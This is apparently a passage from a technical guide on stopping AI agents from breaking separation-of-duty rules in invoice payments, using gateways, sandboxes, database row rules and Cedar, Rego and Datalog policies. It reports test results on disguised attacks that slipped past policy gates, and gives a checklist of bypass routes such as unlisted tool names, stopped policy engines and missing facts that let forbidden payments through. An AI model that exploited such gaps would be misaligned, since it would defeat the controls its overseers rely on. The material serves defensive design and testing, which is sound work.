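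The rule depends on several other settings. The administrator must turn on row-level security for the table and add a separate policy that permits ordinary payments, because a restrictive policy can only take permissions away. The current user has to be Alice, so a trusted component must open the connection in her name, and the agent must not be able to change the user. The database should fill in entered_by and approved_by itself and let nobody edit them. PostgreSQL also skips row-level rules for superusers and, by default, for the table's owner.

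This row-level rule does not work inside a stored procedure that runs with its owner's rights. Such a procedure can write to a table that the agent cannot access, but while it runs, current_user is the owner instead of Alice, so the rule compares the wrong person or does not apply at all. The procedure therefore has to get Alice's identity from the trusted connection and make the comparison itself.

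Network restrictions and sandboxes instead limit what a program can reach. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system restricts a program's access to files, other programs and the network. Suppose run_code runs programs in a sandbox with no ERP password and no connection to the ERP system, the bank or the tool servers. Then *D*(*c*) is empty for every program the agent could write, because none of them can enter, approve or pay anything. The policy can therefore allow run_code without any check of the code. If a program calculates an amount that the agent later passes to enter_invoice, the gateway checks that call as usual.

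A sandbox is not enough once the program needs legitimate access to the business system. Surapani and colleagues note that a sandbox may stop a command that would wipe the disk, but cannot determine whether the user's task authorises sending an email or transferring a file. Nor can it determine whether Alice may pay a particular invoice. A company that opens a connection from the sandbox to the ERP database must again rely on typed operations, procedures and row-level rules.

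### What each layer stopped in Jing's tests

Jing measured several of these defences on a Windows computer. The system puts four components between the agent and the operating system. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a human. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent can submit an action as command text or as a typed record with a named operation, full file paths and typed arguments.

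The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attacks that disguise a dangerous operation, 31 that tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults. Jing ran it on eight variants of the system, from no protection to the full design. The main attack figures cover the disguised attacks, excluding five that could never have run. The table shows four of the variants.

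| Variant | Disguised attacks permitted, of 117 | Ordinary tasks refused, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate that reads command text | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full set of checks, no sandbox | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full set of checks with sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The text gate blocked more than half of the attacks, but 51 still got through. The full design stopped another 15. It differed from the text gate in several ways, so those 15 can't be attributed to typed records or any other single feature. One variant accepted only typed records and let 4 of 18 attacks through (22.2%), but 18 attacks are too few for a comparison with the other designs. As in the prompt experiment, a request for human approval counts as permission, so a deployment in which a second person answers those requests might stop more attacks.

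In Jing's model of how the sandbox behaves, adding it stopped 27 of the remaining 36 attacks. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result, and 5 of those (7.6%) had an effect. The close match with the model's 7.7% is partly luck, because the five attacks among the 94 that the model predicted would succeed were all different from the five that did.

A direct comparison gives better evidence for the sandbox. Jing ran 88 attacks with the sandbox on and again with it off. Of these, 45 were refused with it on but executed with it off, and none did the opposite. One of the five successful attacks exposed a hole in the sandbox by deleting a decoy file outside the agent's permitted folder.

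All six task refusals came from the sandbox, not the policy gate. Jing attributes them to mismatched rules. The gate allowed changes in a temporary folder as well as the agent's workspace, but the sandbox allowed changes only in the working folder. Because the test had only 54 ordinary tasks, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.2% to 22.2%. A company that keeps conflict rules in both a gateway and a database can create the same problem if it updates only one copy.

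The 7.7% also excludes openly dangerous operations. The system still wrongly allowed 23.0% of dangerous actions with the sandbox, compared with 31.1% with the text gate. None of the cases involved an invoice, and a sandbox that protects files would not stop Alice's agent from paying INV-7 through a legitimate payment tool. The finding that applies here is that checking the text of commands missed many attacks, and limiting what a command could reach stopped many of those.

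### Finding the paths that avoid the check

Designers can easily overestimate how much a check covers. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system whose kernel, its most privileged part, checks agents' tool calls. The first version of the work claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system passed through the check. Son rebuilt the test for a later revision and counted 59 paths, of which 43 passed through the check, 10 needed no check, and 6 reached a protected resource unchecked. Son then withdrew the original claim. For separation of duty, whether any path to a payment is unguarded matters more than the share of paths that are guarded.

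The following checks look for such paths. The ones that attempt a payment or break something belong on a test copy of the system.

1. List every way to enter, approve or pay an invoice, including ERP screens, file imports, scheduled jobs, programming interfaces and database accounts. Beside each, write the component that would refuse Alice's payment of INV-7. An empty space is a gap.
2. Find every password, token and saved login that the agent's process can read. Remove any that work on the ERP system, the bank or a tool server without the gateway.
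3. From the agent's machine, try to connect directly to each of those systems. Every attempt should fail.
4. Call a tool that is missing from the agent's list, then register a harmless test tool under a name that no rule mentions and call that. The gateway should refuse both. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that an unexpected name can get a tool past rules that match on names.
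5. Repeat a forbidden call from a subagent, a scheduled run and any other agent platform the company uses.
6. For each tool that accepts a query or program, use it to attempt a forbidden change to a test invoice. The database or sandbox should stop the change even if the gateway allows the call.
7. Ask the running engine which policies it has loaded and what it does when no rule matches. Microsoft's list of dangerous states includes an engine with no policies, a permissive mode left on in production, and a governance library that someone imported but never configured.
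8. Stop the engine, remove its policy file and delay its answer beyond the time limit, one at a time. A test payment should fail each time. Then restore everything and confirm that a legitimate payment succeeds.
9. Using the agent's own account, try to edit the policy, the hook settings, the mapping of tools to duties and the action history.
10. Look for any decision that relies on the model describing its own intentions truthfully. Surapani and colleagues include this question in their pre-deployment checklist and say that most deployments cannot yet answer it satisfactorily.
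11. Match a month of payments on the bank statement against the gateway's decisions and the payments that employees made on ERP screens. A payment that appears in neither record took a route that nobody listed.
12. Repeat the tests after adding a tool, updating a tool server or giving the agent a new account.

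## Writing the rule in Cedar, Rego and Datalog

As an example, suppose the engine checks every payment against the invoice rule, under which no human may release payment for an invoice they entered. Alice's agent, ap-agent-1, calls release_payment for INV-5, which Bob entered, and then for INV-7, which Alice entered. The engine should allow the first payment and refuse the second. We assume for now that a trusted component has already looked up who entered each invoice.

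### Cedar

Cedar represents agents, people and invoices as entities. An entity can have attributes and can belong to a parent entity. For these two calls, the gateway would supply the following:

| Entity | Parent | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| `Agent::"ap-agent-1"` | `Team::"accounts-payable"` | `acts_for` = `Human::"alice"` |
| `Invoice::"INV-5"` | None | `entered_by` = `Human::"bob"` |
| `Invoice::"INV-7"` | None | `entered_by` = `Human::"alice"` |

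The rule takes two policies:

```cedar
// Agents in accounts payable may release payments.
permit (
  principal in Team::"accounts-payable",
  action == Action::"release_payment",
  resource is Invoice
);

// Nobody may pay an invoice they entered.
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"release_payment",
  resource
) when {
  principal.acts_for == resource.entered_by
};
```

`permit` and `forbid` set each policy's effect. The three lines in round brackets are the policy's scope, which limits it to certain principals, actions and resources. `principal in Team::"accounts-payable"` matches any agent in that team. `in` covers any number of levels of parents, so if the team belonged to a finance department, a policy about the department would cover the agent too. `action ==` matches one tool, and `resource is Invoice` requires the resource to be an invoice. In the forbid policy, `principal`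 and `resource` have no constraints, so they match anything. The `when` clause then compares the human the agent acts for with the human who entered the invoice.

For INV-5, the permit policy applies because the agent is in the team, the action is release_payment and the resource is an invoice. The forbid policy does not apply because its comparison of Alice with Bob is false, so Cedar allows the payment. For INV-7, the permit policy applies for the same reasons, but the forbid policy also applies because it compares Alice with Alice. According to Cedar's documentation, a single forbid policy that applies overrides every permit policy, so Cedar refuses the payment. Cedar also refuses a request when no permit policy applies, so an agent outside the team cannot pay anything, even though no policy forbids it. The order of the policies makes no difference.

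Cedar has no loops or recursion, and a policy cannot read a file or call another service. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the lack of loops and stored state as a reason for using Cedar in AWS's agent gateway, because every evaluation finishes, usually in time proportional to the input. However, a Cedar policy can't filter a list of past actions for the relevant ones, which is a drawback for separation of duty.

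A policy can still test a set with `contains`, `containsAll` and `containsAny`, but Cedar's documentation lists no operator that counts a set's members or adds them up. Cedar also has no general way to test every member. Cedar's *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) proposed one, and the developers accepted it that November. They rejected it in May 2024, after finding that even a revised version did not work with the automated policy analysis that Cedar is meant to support.

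`containsAll` fills part of the gap. `context.directors.containsAll(resource.approvers)` tests whether every approver is a director. `containsAll` can't test whether every approver has a spending limit above 48,000 dollars, because that requires reading an attribute of each one. It also returns true when the set of approvers is empty, so a rule that relies on it needs a separate check that somebody approved.

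### Rego

Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, works on JSON documents. `input` is the request, here the one that the gateway sent in the first example. `data` holds whatever an operator has loaded into the engine. This time it contains the history itself, instead of an attribute on each invoice:

```json
{
  "payables_agents": ["ap-agent-1"],
  "staff": ["alice", "bob", "carol"],
  "history": [
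    {"human": "bob",   "duty": "enter", "invoice": "INV-5"},
    {"human": "alice", "duty": "enter", "invoice": "INV-7"}
  ]
}
```

A direct version of the rule looks like this:

```rego
package payments

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action.name == "release_payment"
  input.subject.id in data.payables_agents
  not payer_entered_invoice
}

payer_entered_invoice if {
  some event in data.history
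  event.duty == "enter"
  event.invoice == input.resource.id
  event.human == input.subject.properties.acts_for
}
```

The `package` line gives the rules a namespace. The `default` line makes the answer false unless a rule makes it true. Every line in a rule must hold for the rule to succeed, but if several rules share a name, only one has to succeed. `some event in data.history` makes the engine search for a record that satisfies the lines below it.

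For INV-5, the search finds no match because Bob's record has the wrong human and Alice's has the wrong invoice. `payer_entered_invoice` is therefore undefined, meaning it has no value, so the `not` line succeeds and `allow` becomes true. For INV-7, Alice's record satisfies all four lines, so the `not` line fails and `allow` keeps its default value of false.

Dropping the second rule and looking instead for an entry whose `event.human` is *different* from the payer would miss some violations, because `some` needs only one match. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* describes this as a common mistake. Suppose Alice entered INV-7 and Bob re-entered it after a correction. The search would find Bob's record, and the engine would let Alice pay.

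Rego can calculate more than Cedar. A comprehension builds a new list or set from the records that meet a condition, and functions such as `count` and `sum` work on the result. This expression counts the people who have approved an invoice:

```rego
count({event.human |
  some event in data.history
  event.duty == "approve"
  event.invoice == input.resource.id
})
```

The part before the vertical bar is the value to collect, and the lines after it select the records to collect it from. The curly brackets build a set, so two approvals by Carol count once.

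According to Open Policy Agent's *rego_recursion_error*, the Rego compiler rejects rules that refer to themselves, directly or through other rules, so that evaluation always ends. To follow chains of links, a policy can instead use the built-in function `graph.reachable`, which takes a graph and starting points and returns everything reachable from them. Open Policy Agent's *Graphs* uses it to work out which permissions a department inherits from the units below it. Styra, a company founded by Open Policy Agent's creators, advises against the function for large sets of relationships, because the engine builds the whole graph before the search starts.

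Rego policies can also make HTTP requests during evaluation, as Open Policy Agent's *External Data* explains. A policy could query the ERP system to find out who entered INV-7. The answer would be current, but every payment would depend on the ERP system responding, and the same request could get different answers at different times.

### Datalog

Datalog is an older database query language, and Rego's design is partly based on it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses Datalog to write rules for agents' tool calls, which a monitor called FORGE enforces. *ToolGuardian* uses a related logic language, answer set programming.

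A Datalog program consists of facts and rules. Here are the facts for the two calls:

```prolog
Pays("call-1", "INV-5").  ActsFor("call-1", "alice").  InPayables("call-1").
Pays("call-2", "INV-7").  ActsFor("call-2", "alice").  InPayables("call-2").
Did("bob", "enter", "INV-5").
Did("alice", "enter", "INV-7").
```

The rule needs one line to allow payments and one to deny them:

```prolog
Allow(a) :- Pays(a, i), InPayables(a).
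Deny(a)  :- Pays(a, i), ActsFor(a, h), Did(h, "enter", i).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Names without quotation marks, such as `a`, `i` and `h`, are variables, and each has the same value throughout a rule. The deny rule therefore reads: deny call *a* if it pays invoice *i*, it acts for human *h*, and *h* entered *i*.

For call-1, the engine derives `Allow`. It can't derive `Deny`, because no fact records that Alice entered INV-5, so the monitor lets the payment through. For call-2, the engine derives both `Allow` and `Deny`. Palumbo and colleagues use deny-overrides, under which any denial beats any permission, so the monitor blocks the call. When the engine derives neither, the monitor applies a default that the company chooses. Cedar always refuses such calls, but here the company has to set the default to deny.

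Unlike the other two languages, Datalog allows recursive rules. Suppose Alice starts ap-agent-1, which starts ap-agent-2, which tries to pay INV-7. These rules trace the call back to Alice, where `StartedBy(g, p)` means that *p* started agent *g*:

```prolog
Serves(g, h)  :- StartedBy(g, h), Staff(h).
Serves(g, h)  :- StartedBy(g, p), Serves(p, h).
ActsFor(a, h) :- MadeBy(a, g), Serves(g, h).
```

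The top rule establishes that ap-agent-1 serves Alice, because she started it and is a member of staff. The middle rule is recursive and makes an agent serve whoever its parent serves, so ap-agent-2 serves Alice too. The engine applies the rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new, however long the chain is. This process always ends, because a finite set of facts has only finitely many possible conclusions.

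Recursion through `not` can make rules ambiguous. If one rule allowed a call whenever nothing denied it, and another denied a call whenever nothing allowed it, each conclusion would depend on the absence of the other. Stratified negation prevents this by sorting the rules into layers. A rule may use `not` only on conclusions already settled in a lower layer, so every set of facts has exactly one answer.

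### When a fact is missing

Suppose nothing records who entered INV-7. All three policies above then let Alice pay it.

In Cedar, `resource.entered_by` causes an error because the attribute doesn't exist. According to its documentation, Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error, so only the permit policy applies and the decision is allow. The source code of Cedar 4.11.0 has no other way of handling errors. It includes a test in which a forbid policy reads a missing value while a permit policy covers everything, and the expected decision is allow. Cedar reports the error alongside its decision, but a gateway that reads only the decision will miss the error.

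In Rego, the search finds no matching record, so `payer_entered_invoice` is undefined and `not` succeeds. The same happens if the request doesn't identify the responsible human, or if the whole history fails to load. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so the engine never derives the denial.

A missing fact causes a refusal if the permission depends on it. If ap-agent-1 is missing from the accounts payable team, Cedar and Rego refuse its payments, and so does Datalog when its default is deny. The danger lies in prohibitions, which need a fact before they can apply. The safe approach is to forbid the payment *unless* the facts are present and show two different people. In Cedar, this policy replaces the earlier forbid policy:

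```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"release_payment",
  resource
) unless {
  principal has acts_for &&
  resource has entered_by &&
  principal.acts_for != resource.entered_by
};
```

`has` tests whether an attribute exists. If the attribute is missing, Cedar stops evaluating the `unless` condition without an error and treats it as false, so the policy forbids the payment. Without the `has` test, reading a missing attribute causes an error, and Cedar skips the policy. One Cloud Please, a blog about cloud computing, gives an example of a policy that forbids connections to an administrative endpoint unless the request comes from the administrators' network. The application left the network value out of requests from anywhere else, so Cedar skipped the policy and allowed those connections.

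Cedar's validator checks policies against a schema of the expected data. It can find a missing `has` test, but only if the schema marks the attribute as optional. Cedar doesn't consult the schema when it decides a request, so data that breaks the schema can still lead to a wrong decision. If the ERP connector supplied the text `"alice"` instead of the entity `Human::"alice"`, Cedar would treat the two as different, and even the safe policy would let Alice pay her own invoice. The gateway should therefore check the data against the schema before each decision.

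It should also refuse the call whenever Cedar reports an error. The handler described in *Cedar Authorization*, from the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, does this by default, but it has a separate setting for when the company's own code for supplying extra facts fails. If someone sets that to "proceed", a failed lookup of who entered the invoice lets the payment through. The handler also sends Cedar a fixed resource instead of the invoice, so the rule would have to read `entered_by` from the context.

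The safe Rego version replaces both the `allow` rule and the search:

```rego
allow if {
  input.action.name == "release_payment"
  input.subject.id in data.payables_agents

  payer := input.subject.properties.acts_for
  payer in data.staff

  entries := [event |
    some event in data.history
    event.duty == "enter"
    event.invoice == input.resource.id
  ]
  count(entries) > 0

  every entry in entries {
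    entry.human in data.staff
    entry.human != payer
  }
}
```

The rule finds the payer and collects every record of someone entering the invoice. It requires at least one such record, and the name in each must differ from the payer's. In Rego, a comparison with an undefined value is itself undefined, even with `!=`, so a record without a name makes the `every` test fail and the answer stays false. The `count` line is needed because `every` succeeds on an empty list. The checks against the staff list catch values that exist but are wrong. Without them, JSON's `null` or "Alice" with a capital letter could get the payment through, because both differ from "alice".

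Rego treats failed function calls much like missing data. By default, a built-in function that fails returns undefined and evaluation continues. If a policy looks up the conflict over HTTP and negates the result with `not`, the policy can allow the tool call when the request fails. Open Policy Agent has a strict mode that stops the evaluation instead, but the caller has to turn it on.

In Datalog, the author keeps the original two rules and adds denials for missing or unrecognised people:

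```prolog
HasPayer(a) :- ActsFor(a, h), Staff(h).
HasEntry(i) :- Did(h, "enter", i).

Deny(a) :- Pays(a, i), not HasPayer(a).
Deny(a) :- Pays(a, i), not HasEntry(i).
Deny(a) :- Pays(a, i), Did(h, "enter", i), not Staff(h).
```

Palumbo and colleagues use the same pattern to block a protected call that has no recorded approval. The default must still be deny, because none of these rules applies if the `Pays` fact is missing.

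None of the three safe versions can detect a history that looks complete but is wrong. If Bob and Alice both entered INV-7 and the history contains only Bob's record, every check passes.

### Which rules each language can express

A company may need other rules besides the invoice rule. In the table below, "directly" means the policy needs only records of individual actions and links between entities. "Precomputed" means another component must first calculate a count, total or latest time. The Datalog column describes the language Palumbo and colleagues define.

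| Rule type | Example | Cedar | Rego | Datalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two conflicting duties | A session that has entered any invoice may not release payments | Directly | Directly | Directly |
| The same object | Alice may not pay an invoice she entered | Directly | Directly | Directly |
| Order of steps | The approval must come after the last change to the invoice | Precomputed | Directly | Directly |
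| At least *k* distinct people | Two different people must approve | Precomputed | Directly | Directly, for a fixed *k* |
| Cumulative amount | Alice may release at most 100,000 dollars a day | Precomputed | Directly | Precomputed |
| Chain of any length | The invoice rule also covers agents started by Alice's agents | Directly, with `in` | Directly, with `graph.reachable` | Directly, with recursion |

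No entry is marked "not expressible" because another component can always reduce the hard part of the rule to a number or a yes-or-no fact. Part of the rule is then in that component's code, where someone reading the policy won't see it.

Cedar can test for a conflicting duty or a shared object by looking for an exact record:

```cedar
context.history.contains({
  human: principal.acts_for, duty: "enter", invoice: resource
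})
```

This works only if the records in the set have exactly those three fields, because a record that also included a time would not match. An `entered_by` attribute is safer. Every invoice should have one, so a missing attribute is a sign that something is wrong, but if a record is missing from the history set, a payer who entered the invoice looks the same as one who didn't.

To check that the approval came after the last change, Cedar can compare the two times, but it can't search a list of changes for the latest one. Rego can find it with a comprehension. Datalog can mark an approval as outdated if any change came after it, and then require an approval that is not outdated.

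In Datalog, a rule for two distinct approvers names both of them:

```prolog
TwoApprovers(i) :- Did(h1, "approve", i), Did(h2, "approve", i), h1 != h2.
```

For *k* people, the author has to write *k* such conditions and *k*(*k* − 1)/2 inequalities, which is 3 for three people and 10 for five. In Cedar, another component normally supplies the count, but the common rule that somebody other than the payer must have approved needs no count. The expression `!([principal.acts_for].containsAll(resource.approvers))` checks this rule.

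To enforce a cumulative limit, a policy must add up the payments in the history. Rego can do this itself. Palumbo and colleagues' language has no sum operation, but it can call outside functions, and Soufflé, the engine they use, does support sums. A missing approval record makes a two-approver rule stricter, but a missing payment record, or one with no amount, makes the total too low, so Alice can spend more than her limit. A Rego policy can guard against missing amounts by requiring a number in every payment record, but it can't detect that a whole record is missing.

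In Cedar, the policy has to add the new payment to a precomputed total, and that addition can fail. Cedar's whole numbers stop at 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. If a policy forbids a payment when `context.paid_today + context.amount` exceeds the limit, and the amount comes from the model, a huge amount causes an overflow error and Cedar skips the policy. The validator does not detect this. Subtracting the trusted total from the limit avoids the problem, here with amounts in cents:

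```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"release_payment",
  resource
) unless {
  context has amount &&
  context has paid_today &&
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= 10000000 - context.paid_today
};
```

Cedar can follow a chain of agents if the gateway records each agent's starter as its parent. The test `principal in resource.entered_by` is then true for any agent that traces back to the human who entered the invoice. A missing link produces no error here. The test simply returns false, as it would for an unrelated agent. To catch this, the company can make every human a member of a staff group and refuse the payment unless the agent traces back to that group:

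```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"release_payment",
  resource
) unless {
  principal in Group::"staff" &&
  resource has entered_by &&
  !(principal in resource.entered_by)
};
```

The test is evidence about the chain only if agents cannot belong to the staff group by any other route. `in` also follows every kind of link. If a rule should count only some links, such as those where the starting agent passed on its authority to pay, whoever builds the hierarchy has to leave out the others. In Datalog, the author can add that condition to the recursive rule.

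## Supplying the engine with a record of past actions

The policies above assume that a trusted component has already looked up who entered each invoice. Neither Cedar nor Open Policy Agent keeps that information between calls. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes both as stateless, meaning that they evaluate a request at a single point in time and do not define how the system's state changes as a result. For the engine to check Tuesday's request about INV-7 against Monday's call, another component must have stored that call.

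However good its rules are, the engine needs a record of past actions, because the request to pay INV-7 looks the same whoever entered the invoice. Zhu and Wang (2026) prove more generally, in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, that for some rules, a check that sees only the current action and a fixed list of permitted actions must either allow an unsafe run or block a safe one.

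Sometimes the engine needs a record of what the agent has read. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Sapien*, a policy engine from Google, with a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. A list of permitted tools would let the agent send any amount to anyone. Nobody can write the recipient into the policy beforehand, because the agent learns the name only by reading the transactions. Sapien's policy therefore makes the agent list the transactions first, and allows a payment only if the recipient and amount match one of them. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, such policies ruled out 62–85% of attacks by a fully hijacked agent, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did.

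### Four ways to supply the history

| Method | Who holds the history | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summary in the request | A component that prepares a summary for each call | Part of the rule ends up in that component's code |
| Attribute on the business object | The ERP system | A later change may overwrite the value |
| Query to a history store | A separate database | No decision is possible when the database is down |
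| State kept by the monitor | The enforcement point | Actions that took another route are missing |

For a summary, the gateway looks up the invoice in the action history and adds the relevant facts to the request's context. Suppose Alice entered INV-7 on Monday and Carol then approved it. When Alice's agent calls release_payment on Tuesday, the gateway finds those two records and adds this to the context:

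```cedar
done_by: {
  enter:   [Human::"alice"],
  approve: [Human::"carol"]
}
```

The policy then checks that Alice appears in neither list:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"release_payment",
  resource
) unless {
  principal has acts_for &&
  context has done_by &&
  context.done_by has enter &&
  context.done_by has approve &&
  !context.done_by.enter.contains(principal.acts_for) &&
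  !context.done_by.approve.contains(principal.acts_for)
};
```

Alice is in the `enter` list, so Cedar refuses the payment. This policy would not forbid the same call from Bob's agent. If the gateway finds no records for a duty, it should leave out that list so that the `has` test fails and Cedar refuses. A shorter summary could contain only the duties Alice has performed on the invoice, here "enter". But an empty summary could then mean either that Alice has done nothing or that the lookup has missed her records.

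Summaries keep the policy simple. *ActGov* likewise evaluates a record with a fixed set of fields instead of the agent's whole history, and fills at least one field, for pending obligations, from that history. However, the policy and the gateway have to change together, which Open Policy Agent describes as the danger of putting outside facts into the request. For example, if the company adds a rule about suppliers, a developer also has to extend the summary.

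With the second method, the ERP system records on the invoice who entered it, setting `entered_by` to Alice when her agent's call arrives on Monday. On Tuesday the gateway reads the invoice and passes `entered_by` to the engine, which denies the payment under the invoice policy from the Cedar example. This also works if Alice entered INV-7 on an ERP screen, which a history of tool calls would not include. For INV-8, the policy can follow a link from the invoice to its supplier and compare Alice with `resource.supplier.created_by`.

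The `entered_by` field has room for only one name. If Bob later corrects the amount and the ERP system replaces "alice" with "bob", Alice can pay an invoice she entered. The field should therefore hold a set of people that the system can add to but never remove from. For Alice's company, the ERP record is probably the best place to start, because it already contains most of the facts the conflict rules need. It is less useful for rules about sessions or about which agent acted, since ERP systems rarely record either.

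A history store is a separate database of past actions. The gateway can query it before calling the engine, or a Rego policy can query it during evaluation. According to Open Policy Agent, the built-in functions for querying during evaluation do not retry a failed request. Open Policy Agent's *HTTP* adds that, because of caching, a repeated query may not produce a new request. A cached answer from before Alice entered INV-7 could let her pay it. The same page warns against using the function to change other systems, so a policy should not use it to write to the history.

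An operator can instead copy the history into Open Policy Agent's memory at intervals, which lets the engine keep making decisions when the store is down, but the copy lags behind the store. In Open Policy Agent's example, a central server copies the data every 5 minutes and the engine downloads it every 2, so a change can take up to 7 minutes to arrive. An agent could enter and pay an invoice well within that time. Periodic copies are better suited to facts that change slowly, such as who works in accounts payable.

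The fourth method makes the enforcement point itself remember what it has let through. LeanGuard, which Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe, keeps a journal of events and has three operators for asking about the past. Each can range over events that share a person or agent, a conversation, or a resource, and each can have a time limit. Applied to INV-7, they would work like this:

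| Operator | True when | Possible use for INV-7 |
|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS | A property held at the preceding relevant event | The last event on INV-7 was an approval |
| ONCE | A matching event happened earlier | Alice entered INV-7, so refuse her payment |
| SINCE | A condition has held ever since an earlier event | Nobody has changed INV-7 since Carol approved it |

In tests on customer-service tasks with five language models, agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbade when they ran without LeanGuard, and none when they ran with it. Of the 1,702 calls LeanGuard stopped, 411 lacked a required earlier event or came in the wrong order, although 164 of those broke no rules other than two that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy. Task success was 72.7% without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it when the agent received the reason for each refusal. The difference was not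 statistically significant.

A monitor records only the calls that pass through it. LeanGuard partly makes up for this by also reading the current state of the business system before each decision. The record may also cover too short a period. Tiffany and colleagues track an agent's progress with an automaton, a set of states in which each permitted call moves the agent to the next, but each policy covers a single task. If Monday's entry and Tuesday's payment are separate tasks, the monitor has no record of the entry when it checks the payment.

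### What a call counter leaves out

The Cedar handler in Strands Agents has a small built-in history. Before each tool call, it puts the tool's arguments in `context.input` and some facts about the run in `context.session`, including `call_count`, the number of times the agent has successfully used that tool. According to Strands Agents, the count survives when a session reloads. The documentation's example permits an email only while `call_count < 5`, and says that this allows four emails and refuses the fifth. An administrator should test that boundary, because a count that included only earlier successes would start at zero and allow five emails.

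The counter can limit how often an agent sends email, but it can't enforce the invoice rule. Suppose Alice's agent has entered INV-7 and now wants to pay it. The count supplied with release_payment covers only earlier payments, so it doesn't show whether the agent entered an invoice. A count of 1 for enter_invoice would show that the agent entered an invoice, but not whether it was INV-7 or whether the agent was working for Alice or Bob.

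The API reference for Strands Agents describes two more limits. Each handler belongs to one agent, so Alice's entry agent and payment agent have separate counts. Sharing a handler between them would mix their counts without recording which agent made each call. The counts are also part of the agent's own state, and the `reset_call_counts` method clears them. Clearing them is fine for a rate limit, but other code in the process could erase the history that a conflict rule depends on.

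The handler's `context_enricher` can supply the missing facts. It is a function that the company writes, which receives the tool's name, its arguments and the `invocation_state`, a set of values that the application passes in when it starts the agent. Whatever the function returns becomes part of `context.session`. A version for the invoice rule could look like this:

```python
def add_history(ctx):
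    if ctx["tool_name"] != "release_payment":
        return {}
    invoice_id = ctx["tool_input"]["invoice_id"]
    invoice = erp.get_invoice(invoice_id)
    return {
        "payer": ctx["invocation_state"]["user_id"],
        "entered_by": invoice.entered_by,
    }
```

The model chooses the invoice number, which is harmless because the number only identifies the invoice to be paid. The two names must come from the application and the ERP system. The policy then forbids the payment unless both names are present and different. A company that needs a slower lookup can write its own handler, since Strands Agents lets a handler wait for a database or an authorisation service before returning a decision.

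### Why a token cannot hold a running total

Another idea is to put the history in the agent's credential. The Agent Identity Protocol, a proposal for passing authority between agents, uses signed tokens that can include a budget. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) defines this budget as a ceiling for each token, not a running balance. A 50-cent budget lets an agent spend up to 50 cents on a task, but the token's verifier does not add up what the agent has spent. Prakash leaves that to the software running the agents.

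In the invoice example, a token might allow Alice's agent to release up to 100,000 dollars a day. If the agent requests a payment of 60,000 dollars in the morning and another in the afternoon, each is below the limit and the token is the same both times, so the gateway has to keep the total itself. The gateway also has to record past actions to detect conflicts, because a token issued on Monday morning can list the tools the agent may use but not the fact that it entered INV-7 that afternoon.

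Agents can add a record of completed work, including its cost, to the protocol's longer tokens. These records are optional, and the agent that did the work writes them. The agent's signature identifies who wrote the record, but by default nobody else verifies its contents.

### Deciding what goes into the record

Whichever method a company chooses, it needs a common format for past actions. A record of Monday's entry could look like this:

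```json
{
  "request": "r-881",
  "time": "2026-11-30T10:14:07Z",
  "duty": "enter",
  "objects": ["INV-7"],
  "human": "alice",
  "agent": "ap-agent-1",
  "session": "s-203",
  "status": "succeeded"
}
```

The gateway should write the records for tool calls, and the ERP system should supply those for work done on its screens. The agent's account should not have permission to add, change or delete these records. In LeanGuard, text in a tool's output does not count as evidence, so an injected note that "the customer has already approved" cannot satisfy a rule that requires approval.

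Existing designs differ on whether attempted actions count. The Strands counter includes only successes, whereas Muruaga's gateway adds an action to the history when it admits the call, before the outcome is known. For a conflict rule, a refused call should not count. If the engine blocks Alice from approving INV-6, she hasn't approved it, and a record that she had could later stop her from doing legitimate work. The refusal still belongs in the decision log.

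**What to do when the outcome is unknown.** Suppose the gateway forwards Alice's enter_invoice call and the connection drops before the ERP system replies. The invoice may or may not exist. Sankar and colleagues write a reservation to the journal before the tool runs, so an agent can't repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates permission to make a call, sending it, and proof that it worked. Sending the call uses up the permission, so a retry needs a new decision. A step counts as complete only after the system has checked the actual tool, arguments and result.

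That last rule is right for a required approval but wrong for a conflict. If Alice's entry went through and only the reply was lost, a history of verified results would leave it out, and she could pay the invoice. An unknown action should therefore count against the person who may have performed it, but should never satisfy a requirement:

| Status of the action | Creates a conflict | Satisfies a required step |
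|---|---|---|
| Refused | No | No |
| Sent, outcome unknown | Yes | No |
| Confirmed failure | No | No |
| Confirmed success | Yes | Yes |

Someone then has to settle the unknown cases by checking the ERP system. Zhu and Wang's protocol returns the stored receipt when an identical request is retried under the same request number, and refuses a different request that reuses the number. A payment that timed out can therefore be retried without paying the supplier twice, as long as the payment system also recognises the number.

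The records for an invoice must last at least until nobody can change it or pay it again. Conflicts over suppliers may last longer, such as the 90 days suggested earlier. Putting that limit in the rule is safer than deleting the records after 90 days, because other rules may need them. LeanGuard's operators let a rule ignore events outside a time window while the journal keeps them.

The record above includes the session, agent, human and object, so each rule can look up past actions by the combination it needs. The invoice rule needs both the human and the object. Looking up actions by session or agent would miss some of Alice's work, and looking them up by human alone would stop her from paying anything after she entered one invoice. Checking for the supplier conflict requires the human and the supplier, so a payment for INV-8 needs two lookups, one for the invoice and one for supplier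 V-12.

The gateway also has to update the history as it makes each decision, or two simultaneous calls could both pass before either is recorded.

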